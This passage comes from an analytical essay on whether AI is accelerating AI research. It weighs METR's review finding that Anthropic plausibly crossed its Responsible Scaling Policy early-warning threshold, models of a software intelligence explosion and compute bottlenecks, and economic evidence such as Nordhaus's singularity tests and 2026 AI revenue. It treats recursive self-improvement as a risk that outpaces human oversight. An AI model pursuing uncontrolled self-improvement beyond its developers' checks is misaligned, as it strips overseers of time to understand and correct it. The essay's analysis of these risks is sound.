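Estimates from inside Anthropic are higher. In March 2026, 130 employees reported a median fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, answers in informal Slack polls had reached 12x, about double what The Indian Express reports for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought.

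It is also unclear what people mean when they answer "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a precise meaning, which is that the company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings as well as programming. The essay considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. A researcher who finishes a day's programming in two hours could honestly report a fourfold gain and still fall well short of this standard.

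Even a true gain in productivity does not raise the pace of progress by the same factor. Researchers need compute for their experiments, and a training run takes just as long however quickly someone wrote the code for it. Todd's earlier calculation was that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make progress 1.2 times as fast. A simple rule that fits his figures is

pace = (productivity gain)^0.39

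| Gain in researchers' productivity | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.7x |
| 12x | 2.6x |

If METR's central guesses are right, progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. By this rule, AI would have to make its researchers nearly four times as productive, which is close to their own estimate in March and far below the 12x of October. But the rule is crude, and METR's range is wide. A 1.2x speedup would require a productivity gain of only about 1.7x, while a 2.1x speedup would require about 7x. METR's assessment is therefore compatible both with Greenblatt's modest estimate of productivity and with claims he doesn't find credible.

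### Research that AI leads

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much research their systems can carry out with less human help. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so the figure is consistent with what staff told METR, that assistance matters more than autonomy. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the 26% figure hard to interpret. The rise over six months is more informative, if the models applied the same standard throughout.

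Claude's share of the work does not measure how much faster research is going. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, and Claude's share now takes people no time at all. If they still did the other 74% at the old speed, they could complete only about 1.35 times as much research as before. For a larger gain, AI must also make people faster at the work they still lead. It does this to some extent, but people also spend time supervising Claude, so the index could rise quickly while the pace of progress changed much less, or the other way round.

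OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, the company defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

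OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of such tasks in October. If people were still intervening in half of the successes, the agents were completing fewer than 18% without help. They can still save researchers a lot of time, because attempts are cheap to run and several agents can work at once. But a researcher has to recognize which attempts have failed, and for a short task, checking may take as long as doing the task.

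Neither company's figure shows how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen only slightly faster than Epoch's public trend. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of OpenAI's progress, as METR believes it nearly did at Anthropic, one would expect a larger difference by now. OpenAI may use its systems differently, or its other sources of progress may have weakened at the same time. METR did not examine OpenAI, so its results do not help decide between these explanations.

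### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. A company that improves its models much faster has less time to learn what each one can do before the next is ready, so extreme capabilities could emerge before anyone has prepared for them.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had assessed this risk in its February risk report and decided that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this speedup was happening.

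On 5 November, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it.

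Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her own reading of the assessment and the RSP, it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR as an organization was more cautious, using the word "plausible" and only about the early warning threshold and the July models. The difference is understandable, because METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of either 1.3x or 3x. If the threshold is near a doubling, the evidence is compatible with Anthropic being on either side of it.

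McCandlish wrote on the day METR published that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where it stood against the RSP threshold. Outsiders could check METR's 80% figure only if Anthropic also released some of the evidence it had removed.

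## Would research done by AI keep accelerating or meet diminishing returns?

At Anthropic, people still do the research, and AI makes them faster. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to take over the research, so that each better model also enlarges the workforce that builds the next one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that older technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better chip-design software. But better chips did not create more engineers, whereas better AI software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

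I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In the model economists usually apply, the explosion follows only if the research workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the research.

### Effort against difficulty

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computers, and let R be the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the overall speed, the model is

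growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the pace by about a quarter unless effort rises.

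When people do the research, R doesn't depend on A. Any positive β then slows progress unless companies keep hiring, as chipmakers did to keep Moore's law going. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the effort too. R is then proportional to A, and the model becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows what happens when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

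| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less | The same | 15% more |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Long-run path | Infinite after 46 months | Exponential | Roughly the fifth power of time |

Ideas get harder to find in every column. With β at 0.4, each doubling takes 74% more work than the last but finishes in 87% of the time, because twice as many AI researchers work on it. Successive doublings take longer only if each requires more than twice as much work as the one before.

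Even in the fading case, progress could speed up sharply at first. Suppose research effort jumps tenfold when AI takes over. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes four times as fast. With β at 0.8, A then has to improve 1,000-fold before progress slows to its old pace. If A had been doubling every six months, that improvement would take about 32 months instead of five years.

The model treats λ and β as constants, but they cannot both stay constant forever. There is a limit to what a fixed stock of computers can do, so β must eventually rise and end any acceleration. Nobody knows how far that limit is above what today's systems can do.

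### What past software progress implies

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β before AI takes over, using the record of human research. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing effort must have just offset growing difficulty, which means that

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

For example, if efficiency grew 30% a year while research effort grew 20%, the ratio would be 1.5, as in the accelerating case above. A ratio above 1 implies acceleration once AI does the research.

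Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates from several fields. Epoch AI produced all but the last.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs for solving logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
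| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought warns that it is very rough. According to the report, image recognition is the most relevant to frontier AI, but even there the range includes values below 1.

Forethought then adjusted these figures by judgement. Improvements made after training, such as better prompting, multiply the gains from better training and might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made all of these gains while their computers were getting faster, which may explain some of the progress. To account for a fixed stock of hardware, Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and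 2.

This range covers very different futures. Forethought set λ at 1 for simplicity. At a ratio of 0.5, each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so growth is linear. At a ratio of 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. Forethought considered an explosion at least fairly likely, but that conclusion depends as much on its adjustments as on the data, and a sceptic could choose different adjustments.

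The main measurements also treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. A more efficient model supplies more researchers of the same quality, much as population growth does, while a more capable model can do research tasks that the old one could not.

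The difference matters because copies of one AI system may add less than an equal number of people with different ideas. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that running many agents in parallel helps them get through many problems quickly but helps much less with solving harder ones. If λ were only 0.3 for copies, the speed-up would fade even in the example with β at 0.4. Naam acknowledges that few experiments have been done so far, and better ways of dividing the work could raise λ.

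### Can more researchers replace more compute?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but could run no more experiments than before, most of the researchers might have little to do. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace R in the model with a combination of research compute, K, and labour, L:

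R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If compute stays fixed while AI supplies the labour, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

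In the middle case, extra labour still helps, but less. If γ is one half, the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 fails the test because γλ is only 0.3, which is less than β. Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the last.

The third case limits acceleration much more. If σ is 0.5, compute and labour have equal weights, and the laboratory starts with one unit of each, even infinite labour only doubles research effort. Progress is then about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. An explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

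To estimate σ, they used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year. They looked at how each firm's ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If firms buy so much more compute when it gets cheaper that its share of their spending rises, compute can probably replace labour.

The first version of the analysis found this, with an estimated σ of 2.58, well above 1. But frontier models grew much larger over the decade, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. The second version therefore measures the number of experiments at close to frontier size instead of raw compute. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the firms spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they needed labour and experiments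 together. The second estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

The same firms and the same prices thus lead to opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Their data on research compute are also weak, because they assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs. A constant error in the fraction would not change the estimates of σ, but a fraction that changed over time could. The second estimate is especially vulnerable to such a change, since the assumption means that the number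 of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run stayed the same.

The disagreement is largely about how far researchers can trust small experiments. Forethought is fairly optimistic that they can rely on them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them and stop failing ones early. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work best there. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two most valuable changes of the past decade helped more as models grew, so small tests would have understated their value.

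Human work could become a bottleneck too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones considers a laboratory that has a fixed budget and divides research tasks between machines and people. A 1% improvement in the machines raises the pace of research by s%, where s is the machines' share of research spending. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, s falls as machines improve, because the laboratory moves money to the tasks that still need people.

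Suppose that σ between tasks is 0.5 and that machines and people start out equally cost-effective. Under Jones's formula, research becomes only four times as fast if machines become infinitely good at half the tasks, but 100 times as fast if they become infinitely good at 90% of them. The range of tasks AI can do may therefore matter more than how well it does any one of them.

Training time is another constraint, since the largest models take months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Training would then delay an explosion but not prevent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is more cautious. In its model, once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can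 build on one another, and growing difficulty can later end the acceleration.

### Loops through chips and the economy

The calculations so far hold hardware fixed, which makes an explosion harder. AI could also design better chips, run factories and earn the money to build more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which discoveries in one research sector make other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

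Their exact condition uses a matrix, which is a square table of numbers. Each entry shows the percentage by which one sector's yearly gain rises when another sector's technology improves by 1%. Here is an invented example with two sectors.

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software rises by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Yearly gain in chips rises by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Percentage growth in each sector would slow if the other sector didn't improve. A 1% improvement in software alone raises its yearly gain by only 0.8%, so its percentage growth falls, as in the case with β at 0.8. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%. Percentage growth then increases, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The figure 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive whenever this eigenvalue is above 1.

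In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. Bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This is essentially Kremer's account of ancient growth, with AI systems in place of the extra people.

The simulation shows that weak loops can combine into a strong one, which studies of software alone miss. Its six-year estimate is much less reliable. AI does not yet carry out software research without people, and the loops outside software depend on slow physical work such as building chip factories, so even a loop strong enough to explode might start slowly. The condition that automation be fast enough is also demanding, because the tasks AI automates last are likely to be the hardest.

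### Why progress might fade

The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required more research spending than before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

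A rising price is good evidence that β is above zero, but most models of an explosion already assume that. In the accelerating example, each doubling takes 74% more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that printing and digital networks could speed up discovery even while each advance took more effort, because they let more people build on each other's results. To rule out an explosion, Garicano and Imas would need to show that difficulty grows faster than an AI workforce could. The choice of units also matters, because the price of each point on a logarithmic scale such as the ECI would rise steeply even if software were improving at a constant percentage rate.

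In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Nick Bostrom's model, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad doubts that growth could stay fast for long enough. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

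Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI cannot remove the problem of diminishing returns, because the remaining fish are equally hard to catch whoever is fishing. He adds that even a mild decline in returns becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. One slow component can also limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers made the steps that take nine-tenths of the time instantaneous, but could not speed up the rest, the process would run only ten times as fast.

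His fishing argument is right about β but leaves out the growth of the workforce. The fish get harder to catch, but each catch also increases the number of people fishing. Both effects compound, so the outcome still depends on how λ compares with β. Bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger objections to the case for an explosion, because they could lower λ or raise β as AI improves.

Thorstad also argues persuasively that some defenders of the idea have relied on very little evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers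 also treats general intelligence as the ability to design computers, although many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did.

The same worry applies to Forethought's better evidence. Its estimates of λ/β come from human research on systems far weaker than the ones in question. They could be accurate for the past and still be weak evidence about the ratio after another thousandfold improvement.

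Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

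Ed Felten had worked out what this pattern could mean for self-improvement in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP. Suppose that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponentially more intelligence brings only linearly better designs. If I is a machine's intelligence, then

dI/dt = k log I

If a machine's intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to log I, then raising I from 10 to 1,000 makes the machine 100 times as intelligent but only triples its absolute rate of improvement. Its percentage growth rate falls by a factor of about 33. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than linear.

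In Forethought's version of the model, with λ set to 1, almost linear growth corresponds to a λ/β of about 0.5, so Felten's example is a pessimistic case that Forethought also takes seriously. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but did not claim to have shown that machine design works this way. Chess ratings can't settle the question because they don't measure how much faster a better AI researcher makes AI software improve.

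### Is AI research as easy to check as mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI became superhuman wherever computers could check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks AI research can be checked and practised in the same way, because a model's scores show whether a new training method works. Much of the research also consists of persistently trying ideas and combining methods from neighbouring fields, which current systems do well.

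Patel then estimates that each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work as a person. Current AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people, and they can work all 168 hours of the week, while people normally work about 40. Together, these differences give a factor of roughly 42, close to Patel's figure. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments for reinforcement learning as people have now.

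This is a good argument that AI could learn to do much of AI research. It is a weaker argument that the research would keep accelerating, because it concerns the size of the workforce and gives little evidence of how fast the work gets harder. With λ at 0.6, fifty times as much effort would make progress about ten times as fast. If compute limited research as in the earlier example with σ at 0.5, the same increase in effort would make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

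Checking an answer also takes far more time and computing power in AI research than in most mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a fair test of a new training method may require training a model. A method that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale, and a high score may come from tuning to the benchmark. Patel's comparison works better for problems with quick, reliable tests, such as making existing software run faster, than for choosing which large experiment is worth running.

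Success at checkable work might not spread to other kinds of work either. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), Robin Hanson asks whether an AI that is superhuman at a few subjects can easily learn the rest, or whether developers must train it separately for each. He suspects that intelligence depends less on a few general tricks than Patel's argument seems to require. Hanson thinks the ability to improve AI software could still explode, but this might have much smaller effects on the rest of the world.

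### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, tries to measure the loop as it currently operates. The authors do not assume that AI has replaced researchers. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = (λ/β) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms)

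If the product is above 1, capabilities can keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or compute. If it is below 1, the loop still speeds up progress, but each round of improvement produces a smaller one. Progress could then keep accelerating only if companies increased the other inputs quickly enough.

The paper uses the ECI to estimate that the product would reach 1 if each extra point of capability raised R&D productivity by 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, though the paper finds ample evidence that it had been getting stronger.

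If each point raises research productivity by 15%, a gain of five points doubles it. The loop then exactly sustains itself if doubling research effort adds five points in the long run. At 9% a point, the same five points raise productivity by only 54%, which adds about three more points, which add about two, and so on, for a total of about 13 points including the first five. The loop would amplify an initial gain more than 2.5-fold before fading.

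By this estimate, the loop would need to become about 1.6 times as strong. Naam had estimated that it needed to be five to ten times stronger, so researchers who agree that the loop is too weak disagree about how much stronger it must become. Cunningham's team stresses that both its data and its model are very uncertain. The 9% figure also relies on people's reports of their own productivity, and such reports have often been too high.

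Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary speed-up, which the paper calls a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up while AI improved that process, then slow down as the other came to account for most of the remaining compute. AI might also improve faster only at narrow, checkable skills that help AI research, while its broader skills improved at their usual pace.

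In its November assessment of Anthropic, which came after these estimates, METR saw no clear bottleneck within the next twelve months. It attributed most of the company's speed-up to AI, not to faster growth in training compute. If that is right, extra AI labour can be useful without a matching increase in compute. This counts against the extreme version of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which labour cannot replace experiments at all.

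But METR's results don't show that the loop is self-sustaining. The best ECI score rose by 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026, so at 15% a point, research productivity would have had to rise about 29-fold. By the rough rule used earlier, METR's central guesses imply that AI made Anthropic's researchers nearly four times as productive. Even the 12-fold gain that staff reported in informal polls would come to only about 11% a point if all of it had arrived during those 15 months. The conclusion of Cunningham's team therefore still holds, though METR's finding makes it more likely that the loop will keep strengthening for another year.

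A year without a bottleneck is also too short to show whether the loop will make progress accelerate, stay exponential or fade. In the first table, where the first doubling takes six months, software improves 4.5-fold in the first year if progress is accelerating, fourfold if exponential and 3.7-fold if fading. Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so they are far too imprecise to distinguish these paths.

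## Does the economy show an acceleration, and do economists expect one?

Estimates of software progress may be too imprecise to show whether advances in AI are speeding up AI research, but economic data provide a separate check. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark much more easily than it can fake an increase in what customers buy or what firms produce. Economic output also matters because it pays for the next round of chips and research.

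A broad surge in output per worker would be good evidence that AI had become very useful. The absence of a surge is weaker evidence that AI is not very useful, because businesses took years or decades to learn how to apply steam and electricity.

### Six tests for a singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) proposed ways to tell whether a growth explosion is coming. Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, whether a singularity occurs depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour.

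If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, firms shift their spending towards the input that improves fastest. The economy produces that input, so its growth leads to further growth. If the elasticity is below 1, the slow inputs take a growing share of spending and limit overall growth. Nordhaus ran a simulation in which the elasticity was 1.25, capital improved by 10% a year and the number of workers stayed the same. Growth looked unremarkable for about 70 years and then exploded.

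He then looked for signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| Test | What an approaching singularity implies | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
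| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, but still small | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss the gains in computing itself | No broad rise | Negative |

Two of the six results were positive, and Nordhaus called both weak. (A Futurism article gives two of seven because it describes his first draft.) Capital's share of income might have risen because of housing or measurement errors, and he did not claim to know the cause. He still extended the trend, and at the recent rate capital would receive about 80% of income around 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at that share. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share.

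These dates assume that past trends continue, which people who expect an explosion deny. The tests are more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast, especially since Nordhaus's data end before today's AI models existed.

### What newer data could add

Newer figures for capital's share would help, but they might reveal an acceleration late. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's economic research institute, models how three speeds of automation would affect the US economy by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Capital's share would then be 55%, far below Nordhaus's 80%, even though growth would already be close to his threshold. The speed of the change would be a better signal than the level,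 because a rise of 15 points in about four years is eight times as fast as the trend he found.

Investment is already unusually high. The roughly $725 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP. This should raise information capital's share of total capital, as Nordhaus's fifth test requires. But this spending is weak evidence that AI is useful, because a new data centre counts as output once built, even if nobody uses its chips for anything valuable.

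Productivity growth would be the best evidence, particularly in industries that buy AI rather than sell it, but it is noisy. If growth is normally about a percentage point above or below its trend each year, and AI adds one point, economists would need roughly four years of data to be fairly sure that anything had changed, though they would notice an acceleration to 10% growth almost at once.

### How the slowest task limits the rest

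*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains how AI could become very good at most work without causing explosive economic growth. It treats output as the product of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. More software, for example, does not make up for a shortage of nurses. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that, as a result, industries that improve quickly see their prices fall and shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly become more expensive and take up a larger share.

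A small example shows how strong this effect is. Take an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then

Y = 2/(1/x + 1/y)

where x and y are the amounts of each task that get done. Let x grow by 50% a year and y by 1%.

| Year | Fast task (x) | Slow task (y) | Output (Y) | Growth over the next year | Share of spending on the fast task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
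| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21% | 50% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.05 | 1.85 | 5.2% | 12% |
| 10 | 58 | 1.10 | 2.17 | 1.6% | 2% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 0.04% |

The fast task keeps improving at 50% a year, but within ten years further gains add little to output. Even making the task infinitely productive in year 20 would raise output by less than 0.1%. Growth does surge at first, though, and anyone who measured only the first two years might mistake the surge for the start of an explosion.

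The example keeps people at the same work. In the full model, when machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that remain, and this keeps growth going. Suppose that companies automate a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, and that nothing else improves. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the model's long-run growth rate works out at

growth = θ/(1 − σ)

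With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces annual growth of 2%, about the usual rate in rich countries. For growth of 10%, companies would have to automate 5% of the remaining tasks each year. Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks therefore produces steady growth, and growth accelerates only if that share rises.

In an example simulated by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income settles at around one third even as machines take over nearly everything, because spending keeps moving to the few things people still do. Nordhaus's capital-share test could therefore stay negative even when almost everything is automated.

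The argument's clear weakness is its assumption that people will always have to do some tasks. If AI and robots eventually do all of them, no slow task is left to limit the others, and output can grow as fast as machines can build more machines. Economists who stress weak links and technologists who dismiss them may accept the same formula but disagree about when, or whether, machines will do every task.

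### Revenue, adoption and output in 2026

AI companies' sales have grown faster than almost anything else in the economy. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's finance chief, reported that the company's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. *The Business Times* put it at over $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and six weeks later Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion.

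Whether OpenAI's revenue is accelerating depends on the last of those figures, $70 billion. Growth from $20 billion to $40 billion in seven and a half months is about threefold a year, roughly the same as before. Growth from $20 billion to $70 billion in nine months would be more than fivefold a year. But the jump from $40 billion to $70 billion in six weeks may partly reflect two different ways of counting, so the case for acceleration is weak.

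Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted by Reuters. Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so they show a company's current pace, not what it received over a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had planned for tenfold growth but said that revenue and usage grew at about 80-fold a year in the first quarter, meaning they roughly tripled in three months.

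Despite these doubts, the revenue is good evidence that the systems do something people value. The two companies' combined $135 billion would still be under half a per cent of US GDP even if every customer were American. But if it tripled every year for four more years, it would reach about $11 trillion, more than a third of US GDP in 2025. Before then, either growth will slow sharply or AI will have visibly changed the whole economy.

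Adoption by ordinary firms is much slower. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If the share keeps rising by six points a year, it will reach half in a little under five years. If it follows an S-curve, that will take about three and a half. This share doesn't reflect how much each firm uses AI, so it wouldn't change if a company went from a few chatbot accounts to automating whole departments. That may explain how revenue can triple while adoption rises slowly.

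AI use also doesn't translate fully into output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

This is close to what the weak-link formula predicts. If coding makes up 36% of the work needed for a release, the elasticity is 0.5, and the other work stays the same, then 2.8 times as much coding gives about 30% more releases. The other work includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. Downloads are also limited by how much time people have to try new software. Developers may learn to use AI for testing and design as well, and releases would then catch up with coding. For now, measures of AI's activity greatly overstate its effect on what reaches users.

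### The case for 4% or 5%

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion of AI capabilities is already happening, but they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, roughly twice the current US rate.

They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates, because small differences in growth compound into enormous differences in wealth. The table applies their advice to several forecasts, assuming each rate lasts 15 years.

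| Forecast | Growth a year | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4% to 5% | 1.8x to 2.1x |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 15% | 4x to 8x |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 30% | 51x |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | 100% | About 33,000x |

Aschenbrenner and Douglas don't claim that their rates would last that long, but the last row shows why a forecast of annual doublings must explain what people would be buying. The baseline is also less modest than it sounds. If growth rises steadily from 2% and the economy doubles in 15 years, growth must reach about 7.5% a year by the end.

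Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits an explosion. Once capital can replace labour, investment no longer runs into a shortage of workers, and even a textbook model can produce double-digit growth. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not on personal services, scarce materials or other goods that still need human work.
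- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
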